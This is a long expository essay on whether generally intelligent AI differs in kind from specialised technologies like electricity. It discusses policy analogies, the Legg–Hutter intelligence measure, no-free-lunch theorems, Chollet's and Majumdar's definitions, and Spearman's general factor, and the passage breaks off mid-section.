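# Do general intelligences differ in kind from specialised technologies?

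## The question, and the two meanings of "general"

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, and also the name for those systems. The best known today are language models, which learn statistical patterns from very large bodies of text and can then write, translate, program and answer questions. Nobody can yet observe the long-run effects of such systems, so forecasters tend to reason from an older technology whose effects are on record, such as the printing press, steam power, electricity or computing. Critics reply that a machine able to learn many kinds of thing belongs to a different class from those inventions, which each did one fixed kind of thing. They think the record of electricity may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of AI.

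### One comparison, two conclusions

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, compared AI to electricity when he spoke to G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026. ETV Bharat's *Tech Executives Sing Praises Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that he said refusing AI would be "approximately as bad of an idea" for a country as refusing electricity was more than a century ago. He had first admitted to being biased and asked his listeners to forgive the analogy, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que usar la IA “no es negociable”* (2026). He said that electricity also brought complications and took time to make safe, yet society moved fast, and people now expect the lights to work without thinking about it. He predicted that within ten years they would expect AI everywhere in the same way and talk about it less. When he discussed uses of AI that OpenAI might dislike,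 he said that he does not like everything people do with electricity either, according to Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders*.

A South African columnist answered him by accepting the comparison. *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?* in The Citizen argues that electricity comes with many rules. People selling houses need a certificate for the wiring, bathrooms have no plugs, circuit breakers cut the current when something goes wrong, and trained electricians do the work because amateurs get hurt. The column concludes that if AI is the new electricity, it needs strict regulation too, but that the ministers had agreed to little more than reviewing rules that no longer fit.

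Both men and the columnist have their facts about electricity right, and a government could consistently follow both arguments by adopting AI everywhere and regulating it hard. As advice to that meeting, though, the arguments supported opposite approaches to regulation. Gizmodo reported that the American hosts hoped to persuade ministers to take a hands-off approach. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks*, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told the ministers to treat AI like roads, electricity and the internet, and urged them not to regulate harms that were still hypothetical.

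Altman himself went beyond the comparison during the talk, making two claims that nobody could have made about a light bulb. According to Infobae, he said that a child growing up today will never be smarter than AI, and that work that once took a new company three months now probably takes about 17 minutes with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. But when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, asked who would tell the machines what to work on, Altman returned to an answer much like a power company's, that OpenAI supplies the engine and users must decide what to do with it.

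Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) call loose comparisons of this sort "gestalt analogies" in *AI is (not) the new*. These convey how big a change is supposed to be, but don't specify which property of the technology is being compared. Ministers and columnists can then each pick the property that suits them.

### Breadth of use and breadth of ability

Part of the trouble lies in the word "general", which has two meanings in this debate. The newsletter joiningdots, in *Artificial general-purpose intelligence*, traces one of them to the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who in 1995 wrote of "general purpose technologies". A general-purpose technology spreads across many industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet as examples, and counts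 AI among them. (Economists shorten the term to GPT, which has nothing to do with the GPT in the names of OpenAI's models.)

The other meaning comes from psychology and AI research. General intelligence is the ability to achieve, or learn to achieve, many different goals in many different settings, including ones that nobody built the system for. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), similarly define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and the wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. The definition doesn't require human-level ability, though many writers add that requirement, especially when they discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI). The technology analyst Benedict Evans points out in *Ways to think about AGI* that a dog has general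 intelligence, as well as a far better sense of smell than ours.

Economists, then, judge generality by where people use a thing, while psychologists judge it by what the thing can do by itself. Five examples show how much these judgements can differ.

| | Breadth of use | Breadth of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | One job, in kitchens | One job |
| Electric motor | Factories, trains, pumps, most household appliances | Turns a shaft |
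| Stored-program computer | Nearly every industry | Carries out any program, once somebody has written it |
| Chess engine | Playing and analysing chess | Better than any human at chess, useless elsewhere |
| Current AI agent | Programming, office work, research and much else, still spreading | Attempts a wide range of tasks from a request in plain language, with uneven success |

The motor is about as general as a technology can be in the economist's sense, but it has no generality in the psychologist's. It came to be used so widely because people designed lathes, lifts and refrigerators around it. A dog is general in the psychologist's sense but not in the economist's. The chess engine plays strongly but scores low on both scales. It cannot find its way to city hall, an example from Chilson and Schwitzgebel, and a self-driving car cannot offer a legal chess move even with a chessboard in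 full view of its cameras.

The computer is hard to classify. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory alongside its data, so one machine can do anything for which somebody can write instructions. In that sense it is as general as a machine can be, but people have to supply the method, and without a programmer it can't handle a new problem. According to joiningdots, people did the thinking with earlier computers, whereas generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) works out for itself how to complete intellectual work. If that is right, the useful distinction is between machines that people can set to do almost anything and machines that work out how to do it themselves. Electricity and the computer would then both belong to the first group.

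An AI agent is more than a model. A language model generates outputs, and an agent adds machinery for choosing and carrying out actions. A service that customers use also adds infrastructure, permissions and an organisation with responsibilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws this distinction and warns against inferring a system's autonomy or memory from the generality of the model inside it. It is just as risky to infer that a model is general from the range of tasks the whole system can do. Language models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", and according to joiningdots the failure faded because engineers routed counting to ordinary code, not because the models learned to count. When people widen a system's range one patch at a time, the range grows through human work, as an appliance's does. A wide range is therefore evidence of general intelligence only to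 the extent that the system widened it itself.

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. joiningdots reads this as the economist's definition. That seems only half right, since the Act avoids any comparison with human thinking but defines generality by the tasks a model can perform, not by how many industries use it.

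*Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) deliberately combines the two meanings. It calls AI a "General Purpose Cognitive Technology", with applications as broad as human thought, and expects it to spread faster than farming or steam did. Unlike the older term, this label implies that AI has many uses *because* it has a general ability. The motor came to have many uses in a different way, and a forecaster who applies the motor's timetable to AI is assuming that this difference doesn't affect the timing.

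### What a difference in kind would involve

The critics contrast specialised technologies with general intelligences. Specialised technologies are devices and systems that people build to perform a fixed range of functions. People supply the purpose and deal with whatever falls outside that range. A dishwasher and a power drill have little else in common, but their fixed function, outside purpose and human inventor are enough to support many forecasts. Each will do roughly the same thing next year as it does now, demand for it will follow what people want done, and improvements will depend on engineers. General intelligences may share no such set of features, because each could be general in its own way.

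In both halves of the question, a difference in kind means one that more of the same property would not produce and that has consequences the other class lacks. A dishwasher with twice the capacity washes twice the dishes but comes no closer to cooking. The definition needs both conditions because a difference can meet the second without the first. If two lumps of uranium-235 differ only in size, the larger may exceed the critical mass and sustain a chain reaction while the smaller does not. This is a difference of degree with entirely new consequences, and anyone who forecast the larger lump's behaviour from the smaller one's would be badly wrong. AI could turn out the same way, in which case the critics would be wrong to call the difference one of kind but right that specialised technologies are a poor basis for forecasting AI.

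The contrast contains three claims that evidence can support or sink separately.

The *breadth claim* holds that general intelligences can take on new kinds of task in a way no specialised technology can. Testing it requires a task distribution, which is the set of tasks a system may face, weighted by how often each occurs or how much it matters. A system can be broad relative to the tasks of an office but not those of a forest. The claim would gain support if a system succeeded at tasks that differ in structure from anything in its training, with no new engineering for each, or if training in one field improved its performance in an unrelated one. It would count against the claim if systems succeeded only at tasks covered by their training data, if every new kind of task needed its own patch, or if older machines were shown to do the same thing to a lesser degree. *How Could AI Eliminate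 Humanity?* leans towards this last possibility, since automated planning, adaptive control and learning from feedback all have long histories. It singles out how broadly people can now reuse one learned system as the development that deserves attention.

According to the *variety claim*, general intelligences differ from one another in what they are general at, so knowing one tells us little about the next. Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend a similar view. They call AI a "strange intelligence", one that combines superhuman skill in some areas with failures few humans would make, and they think no single scale can rank minds without arbitrary choices about which tasks to count and how heavily. A jagged profile is a pattern of abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find no harder. Jagged profiles would support the variety claim if their peaks and gaps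 fell in different places from one system to the next. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many different tests; psychologists call the human one *g*. A general factor that held across people, animals and machines, with the same tasks proving hard for all of them, would undermine the variety claim. A general factor among AI models alone would be weaker evidence against it, since models with similar training might resemble one another without resembling other kinds of intelligence.

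If, as the variety claim holds, one general intelligence is a poor guide to the next, then comparing AI with a human employee is no safer than comparing it with electricity, and last year's AI may mislead us about next year's. The variety claim's best advocates, Chilson and Schwitzgebel, also offer little support for the breadth claim. They argue that every intelligence is narrow in some ways and has some generality, so no sharp break separates the narrow from the general. A reader therefore can't simply cite them for both halves of the contrast.

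The *role claim* is that AI can do the work of the users and inventors on whom every earlier technology depended. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every such activity would design better machines and would be the last invention people need to make. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) places AI among the general-purpose technologies and adds that it substitutes for reasoning and problem-solving, can act without human intervention, and might improve itself, which no earlier technology could do on its own. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) makes a narrower version of the claim. Writing, print and calculators stored or carried the products of thought and left the reasoning to people, whereas AI agents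 offer a replacement for inference. Any claim that AI is discontinuous with earlier technologies has to rest on that difference.

A fall in the human effort needed per result would be evidence for the role claim, particularly in finding uses for AI, checking its work and building the next version. Faster diffusion would also be evidence. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households, as distinct from its invention or improvement, and it should be faster if AI can do part of the adapting that firms had to do for themselves with electricity. A lasting need for people to set the purposes, catch the errors and reorganise the work would be evidence against the claim. In answer to Lutnick, Altman said that OpenAI would not, and should not, be the one to decide what to ask of AI. That leaves the user's part of the role with people, even if founders and programmers give up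 much of theirs.

### How an argument from analogy works

The electricity comparison is an argument from analogy, which uses a known case, the source, to draw a conclusion about another case, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out its form: source *S* and target *T* are similar in certain known respects; *S* has a further feature *Q*; therefore *T* also has *Q*, or something like it. The premises give the conclusion some support but never make it certain. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes called the accepted similarities the positive analogy, the accepted differences the negative analogy, and the features of the source not yet known to have a counterpart in the target the neutral analogy. The predicted feature, *Q*, always belongs to this last group.

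The philosopher Mary Hesse laid such arguments out in two columns. Here is the comparison from Chapel Hill in roughly her form.

| | Electricity (source) | AI (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted similarities | Serves many industries; needs costly infrastructure; can do harm | The same |
| Accepted difference | Delivers energy, whatever the customer does with it | Produces different work for each request |
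| Altman's prediction | Refusing it was a bad idea; people stopped noticing it | Refusing it would be a bad idea; people will stop noticing it |
| The columnist's prediction | Strict rules made it tolerably safe | Strict rules are vital here too |

Hesse called the relations across the columns horizontal and those within a column vertical. The vertical relations matter more, because they explain why the shared features should produce the predicted one. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun as Earth does, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons, and thought it not unreasonable that they have inhabitants too. He had found several horizontal relations, but he had little reason to think that moons and orbits produce life. The pharmacologist Schaumann had a stronger analogy in 1934. He noticed that meperidine, which has a chemical structure like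 morphine's, made the tails of mice curve into the same S shape, and he guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effect. Chemical structure plausibly causes such effects, and tests on animals and people showed that the drug relieved pain. Bad analogies can also last a long time. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tuning forks and searched the spectra of light for harmonic patterns, until quantum mechanics explained the lines in a different way. The philosopher Paul Bartha criticises Hesse's theory and the usual rules of thumb for judging analogies for relying too heavily on horizontal relations, and *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* takes up this criticism.

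The vertical reasons for electricity differ from one prediction to the next. People who refused electricity lost out because so many later machines ran on it. That reason depends only on breadth of use, so it could apply to AI even if the breadth, variety and role claims were all true. Wiring rules work because current does its damage through a few known routes, such as shock, fire and overload, and behaves the same way in every house. The breadth claim casts doubt on whether the dangers of AI are limited to a few known routes. The columnist may well be right that AI needs strict rules but wrong to expect them to resemble a wiring code.

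Qadri and colleagues add a distinction that helps identify the vertical relation. Structural consequences follow from a technology's mechanism, while contingent ones depend on what institutions and people choose. Thousands of identical copies were a structural consequence of the printing press. The division of the Catholic Church was contingent, since it also depended on movements to translate scripture and princes willing to protect the reformers. Contingent consequences don't transfer reliably from one technology to another, even when the machines are alike.

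How close an analogy has to be depends on what it is for. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews comparisons between AI and nuclear technology and finds several uses for them despite large differences, such as warning of what not to do or proving that serious people once proposed international control of a dangerous technology. Copying nuclear policy to AI requires a much closer match. So does forecasting, because a forecast fails if the one feature it depends on is missing.

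### The main positions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a "normal" technology, in a sense that includes electricity and the internet. Evans is less confident, but expects AI to follow the pattern of its earlier waves and become just more software and more automation. According to joiningdots, general-purpose AI has already arrived and matters a great deal whether or not AGI ever arrives. Kevin Kelly, whose essay is praised in *The New Atlantis*, denies that humans have general-purpose minds and expects that machines won't have them either.

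Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that "intelligence" is a suitcase word packed with unrelated processes, and that metaphors likening software to minds misdirect law and policy. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* bases its case for a difference in kind on self-improvement. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* bases its case on the replacement of inference, though it says only that AI "may" differ in kind. *Analysis of key AI analogies* holds that no precedent comes close to matching AI across more than fifty features that matter for governing it. It also reports that the experts its author has worked with base their thinking on very different precedents.

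## What mathematical theory says about generality

The British mathematician Alan Turing described the idea behind the stored-program computer in 1936, before one had been built. He imagined devices that read and write symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules, with each table suited to one job. He proved that one such device, the universal machine, can do the job of any other by reading that device's table from its own tape and carrying out the steps.

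Universality lets a machine run any program, but it doesn't give the machine the ability to find the right program for a new job, which is what the breadth claim concerns. Suppose the shortest program for some new job is 100 bits long. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> strings of that length, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all. Some would never finish running, and Turing also proved that no general method can pick those out in advance.

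### A formula for universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence exactly. Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, they judge it by success at goals across many environments. An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it deals with. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In their Two Coins game, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If they are biased, a capable agent would notice after some rounds and change its guess.

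Their measure of intelligence is a weighted sum over all such games:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and its rewards define the goal. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
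- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, its Kolmogorov complexity.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

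Nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments, so some must count more than others. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when $k$ runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. That answer is consistent with the data, and people reject it only because its rule is complicated. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

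The formula gives a low score to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Chess has little weight in the formula because its rules take a fairly long program to describe, so even perfect play would add little to Deep Blue's score, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of the rewards each action has brought, picks the best entry nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random.

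The crude learner can improve further. If it remembers its last two moves, it can discover that a certain game gives a reward only when it alternates between "up" and "down". If it also looks two steps ahead, it will climb a playground slide, which earns nothing, to get the larger reward for sliding down. Memory and foresight can grow by small amounts, and the formula contains no threshold at which an agent becomes general. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, weights each by its simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter doubt that people would come close to AIXI's score, because much of the human brain handles input from the human senses. They suspect that some learning algorithms might score better than people.

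Nobody can build AIXI or calculate $\Upsilon$. To establish $K(\mu)$, one has to show that no program shorter than the best one found describes the environment, but some shorter programs will still be running with no sign of whether they will ever stop. A longer search can lower the estimate, but one can never tell whether it has reached the true value. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore call the measure only asymptotically computable and acknowledge that a practical test is not straightforward to build. A tester could try an agent on a random sample of programs and replace $K$ with a measure of complexity that also counts running time.

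### The choice of reference machine

A second difficulty, which approximation doesn't solve, is that the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Anyone who uses the formula must therefore first choose a universal machine as the reference. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translating program, so changing the machine lengthens the shortest descriptions by at most the length of the translator. But the formula uses this length as an exponent, so a translator of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter conceded that a new reference machine can change how agents rank, but expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

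The effect can be arbitrarily large, according to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). For any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. On some reference machine, this environment has a very short description and so receives most of the weight. Measured on that machine, doing nothing earns almost the highest possible score. An AIXI that uses the same weights will also do nothing, unless it expects almost no reward from continuing to do nothing, and so it never learns that the penalty doesn't exist. If the policy is very bad, this AIXI scores close to the minimum when measured on the original machine.

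Leike and Hutter conclude that scores on the measure are "entirely subjective". They regard their rigged machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator between machines doesn't exclude the rigged ones either, at least in one direction, because with a tolerance of one in a thousand, the rigged machine needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

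A program that only predicts the next symbol in a sequence avoids the problem, because changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of errors. Such a program sees the correct symbol whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

### No free lunch

One way to avoid the dispute over weights would be to weight all possibilities equally, but the no-free-lunch theorems show that no algorithm would then do better on average than any other. David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version for search and optimisation in 1997. For learning, according to *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026), all algorithms have the same expected error on cases they haven't yet seen if one averages equally over every possible target.

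In a small example, a function *f* assigns 0 or 1 to each number, and a learner that knows only that *f*(1) = 1 must predict *f*(2) and *f*(3). A learner that guesses "1, 1" assumes that the first value repeats, while one that guesses "0, 1" assumes that the values alternate.

| True continuation | Bits right with "1, 1" | Bits right with "0, 1" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
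| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average, all four equally likely | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average, "1, 1" at 0.7 and the others at 0.1 each | 1.6 | 1.0 |

With equal weights, no guess beats any other on average. Suppose instead that repetition is more likely, with a weight of 0.7 on "1, 1" and 0.1 on each of the other three sequences. Guessing "1, 1" then averages 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × (0 + 1 + 1) = 1.6 correct bits, and guessing "0, 1" averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 0) = 1.0. If alternation were more likely, with the 0.7 on "0, 1" instead, the two averages would swap.

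Equal weights describe an odd world, in which past observations give no information about future ones. Knowing that *f*(1) = 1 leaves *f*(2) equally likely to be 0 or 1. Most long strings of bits have no pattern, and fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. When critics cited the theorem against their measure, Legg and Hutter replied that it doesn't apply, because the measure doesn't weight environments equally. They allowed that a similar limit might exist for agents that a computer can run, but they knew of none. An online essay, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, dismisses the theorems, arguing that an intelligence needs to do well only in "almost all/most" environments. That reply is too quick, because "most" depends on how environments are counted, and if every possibility counts equally, most environments are noise.

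Generality is therefore always relative to a task distribution. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI starts out knowing nothing about Earth, but that Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to roads.

### Learning in a structured world

The theorem still leaves room for a useful general learner. In a ten-bit version of the example, the first bit is 1 and the world contains only two patterns, all ones and strict alternation. A specialist built to guess 1 every time gets all nine remaining bits right on the first pattern and four on the second. A specialist built to guess the alternating sequence gets four right on the first and nine on the second. A learner that guesses 1 for the second bit, then follows whichever pattern fits the answer, gets nine right on the first and eight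 on the second. If the patterns are equally likely, the learner averages 8.5 and each specialist 6.5. Over all 512 possible continuations, all three average 4.5, as the theorem requires.

A learner can allow for many more possible rules while making only a few more mistakes. Suppose one of 1,024 candidate rules is correct, and the learner always makes the prediction given by most of the rules that haven't yet failed. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes, however long the sequence runs. Doubling the number of rules raises this limit by only one, so with a billion rules it is about thirty. The learner needs much more computation, however, because it has to keep checking a billion rules, and the guarantee no longer holds if the correct rule isn't on the list.

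A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* cited a relative of this method, the weighted majority algorithm, as a solution to the problem of combining specialists. Another commenter answered that the hard part is combining systems from different areas, such as one for dealing with people and one for forecasting the stock market. The first replied that in principle every prediction problem comes down to predicting bits. That is true, but as with Turing's machine, a common format for all problems doesn't supply the rules that solve them.

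### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The predictor with "always 1" built in scores perfectly in its own world without learning anything. A definition based on performance doesn't distinguish such a system from one that worked out the pattern for itself. Legg and Hutter accept this, and would call even an absurdly large table of ready-made answers intelligent if it earned high rewards across many environments.

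The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that he defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a scope of tasks. The definition takes into account what the system has from the start, whether from evolution or from its builders (priors), the practice or data it receives (experience), and how far the new tasks depart from what it already knows (generalisation difficulty).

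Two programs could reach the same strength at a new board game, one after ten million practice games and the other after a hundred. They would be equally skilled, but on Chollet's definition the second would be far more intelligent, provided that its builders didn't write the strategy into it. With enough data or enough hand-written rules, developers can make a system highly skilled at almost any known task, but that skill is little evidence of how the system would handle the next one. Evidence for the breadth claim should therefore include how much practice each new kind of task required. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles attempt to test this.

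His definition gives a dishwasher a score of zero because it doesn't learn from washing. A thermostat that learns when a household gets up scores a little above zero, over a tiny scope of tasks. So the definition separates machines that learn from machines that don't, but some specialised devices are among those that learn.

### Are humans general?

Chollet takes human intelligence as his benchmark, although he considers it general only in a limited sense. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at New York University, objects to the word "general" altogether and holds that human intelligence is specialised. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis considers the brain extremely general, in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

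LeCun developed his case in February 2026 with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They argue that evolution shaped people to survive in the physical world, and that people mistake their narrow range of abilities for a general one because they can't see their own blind spots. Chess feels harder than walking, but it is much easier for computers. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, loses to programs that are not especially difficult to write, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

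The breadth claim is about whether people can take on new kinds of task. Carlsen's defeats show only that people play chess poorly compared with computers. People didn't evolve to play chess, yet a child can learn it. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can quickly learn a wide range of things, but deny that people can adapt at a high level to tasks far from those they evolved for.

They reply to Hassabis that even if the brain were roughly equivalent to a universal machine, which they doubt, finite memory, time and attention would restrict it to a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is correct, since the table for a typical function of 300 yes-or-no inputs has more entries than the observable universe has atoms, and no brain could hold it. But no computer could hold it either, so the limit applies equally to every physical system and doesn't show that humans are especially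 narrow. The same dispute arose earlier in the comments under *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, which points out that people would be hopeless at predicting a random Turing machine. One commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could do it, and that people have nevertheless specialised in chemical engineering, programming and hundreds of other fields that evolution never prepared them for.

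Hassabis's argument also has a weakness, because an old home computer would qualify as general if generality meant universality given unlimited time and memory. His claim is about learning, which is more demanding than running programs, but learning an arbitrary computable function may take unlimited data, which no person has. The two men seem to weight tasks differently. LeCun counts all possible functions, whereas Hassabis's argument is plausible for the tasks that people meet or invent.

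Goldfeder and colleagues also reject most existing definitions of AGI as infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to assess. They think a definition limited to what humans can do is inconsistent because human abilities aren't general. They find Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible and cite the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions that cover every computable task. That argument fails against a measure that weights tasks unequally. It also treats a scale as a target, but a scale can be useful even if nobody reaches the top. They add that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. This assumes that learning one task never helps with another, though they acknowledge elsewhere that it sometimes does.

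Their goal is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to outdo people at anything people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how fast it learns. This goal is more ambitious than many definitions of AGI, so their rejection of the word "general" is no reason to expect a modest machine. Their argument depends on a distribution of tasks, but they don't specify one because they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. They also expect specialists to do best on individual tasks.

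### The relativity of AGI

Majumdar builds the task distribution into the definition. AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*) means that agent *A* is generally intelligent relative to a family of tasks *T*, a distribution *μ* over those tasks, a scoring method *Π* and a budget *B* of computing, memory, data, time and tools. (In Legg and Hutter's formula, *μ* was a single environment.) The agent must meet nine conditions. The breadth condition requires it to reach a set score on a task drawn from *μ* with probability at least 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is the tolerated failure rate. Other conditions require, for instance, that practice on some tasks improves its results on new ones and that it copes with modest changes to a task.

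Majumdar concludes that "*A* is AGI" has no definite meaning unless we specify a distribution of tasks. The conclusion is sound, but the proof is weak. Majumdar takes one task the agent does well and one it does badly, and puts all the weight first on one and then on the other. A distribution of a single task hardly tests generality, and the no-free-lunch theorem supports the conclusion better.

The more dramatic results are weaker. Majumdar claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy an agent's generality, but the proof has to move more than *δ*, the failure rate the definition tolerates, onto a task the agent fails. If an agent fails on 1% of tasks and the definition tolerates 5%, the breadth condition survives any change that moves up to 4% of the probability. Real systems may still be fragile, because slightly rewording every task would count as a complete change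 of distribution on this measure. The proof that universal robustness is impossible relies on the inequality 1 ≤ 1 − *δ*, which is true only if the definition tolerates no failures.

Another of Majumdar's theorems supports general learning more strongly than Majumdar acknowledges. The expected gap between an agent's average score on *n* practice tasks and its score on fresh tasks from the same distribution is at most $\sqrt{2I/n}$, where *I* is the amount of information about the practice tasks that the agent retains. This bound shrinks as *I* falls or *n* rises, so a small *I* makes practice scores a more reliable guide to scores on fresh tasks, whereas Majumdar infers that it makes evidence of transfer unreliable.

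A last argument uses Rice's theorem, according to which no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Majumdar infers from this that no agent can certify its own general intelligence, and that plans for self-improving AI which depend on such certificates make no sense. But Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents have fixed budgets. For a finite list of tasks, a tester could in principle run the agent on each one until the budget ran out. Developers can also use good test results to improve a system, without a perfect certificate.

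Majumdar calls AGI timelines category errors, which is fair when a forecast gives a date without defining AGI. But a forecast that specifies the tasks, the required score and the budget is meaningful by Majumdar's own standard.

### Room for breadth and variety

The breadth claim is false if all possible tasks are weighted equally, because no learner then beats any other. It can be true for tasks with shared structure, and the list of 1,024 rules shows how one learner can cover many cases that would otherwise need separate machines. The mathematics doesn't establish whether any existing AI system is such a learner, or how long its list is. It also doesn't support the idea of a sharp break, since a list can grow one rule at a time.

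The variety claim is at least coherent. Suppose two environments carry equal weight, and one agent earns full reward in the first and nothing in the second, while another does the reverse. If the agents earn the same reward everywhere else, they have the same $\Upsilon$, and a forecaster can't use the score to predict which of them will fail where. Changing the reference machine can put either one ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that a single scale of intelligence needs arbitrary choices therefore holds even for a scale as abstract as $\Upsilon$.

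There are also limits on how much general intelligences can differ. Legg and Hutter note that an agent with a very high $\Upsilon$ must do well in most simple environments, so two such agents can't differ much there. Similarly, if two learners face the same world with different lists of rules, and both lists contain the correct one, each makes a limited number of mistakes, and after that their predictions agree. If one list lacks the correct rule, they may disagree forever. General intelligences should therefore differ most on tasks for which at least one of them has no suitable rule.

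## What studies of humans and animals show

The mathematics does not settle whether any real mind is a broad learner. Psychologists have looked for evidence since the early twentieth century, mostly by giving the same people or animals many different tests and checking whether those who do well on one also do well on the rest.

### Spearman's general factor

*"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), by the English psychologist Charles Spearman, compared schoolchildren's marks with how well they could tell apart similar tones, shades and weights. His samples were small. One had 24 children from a village school, and another had 33 boys from a preparatory school, 22 of whom took music lessons.

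He used correlations, which range from 1 (two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly) through 0 (they are unrelated) to −1 (one rises as the other falls). At the preparatory school, every subject correlated with every other, and so did two abilities that seem to have little to do with Latin or algebra.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling tones apart | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
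| Musical talent | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The school subjects fall in the same order in both rows, and Spearman found the same order in their correlations with one another. Musical talent correlated more strongly with every school subject than with the ability to tell tones apart (0.40).

A single shared ability would explain this regularity. A test's loading is its correlation with that ability, and if two tests have nothing else in common, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. If three tests had loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the first and second would correlate at 0.72, the first and third at 0.54, and the second and third at 0.48. Each of the other tests would therefore correlate most strongly with the test that has the highest loading.

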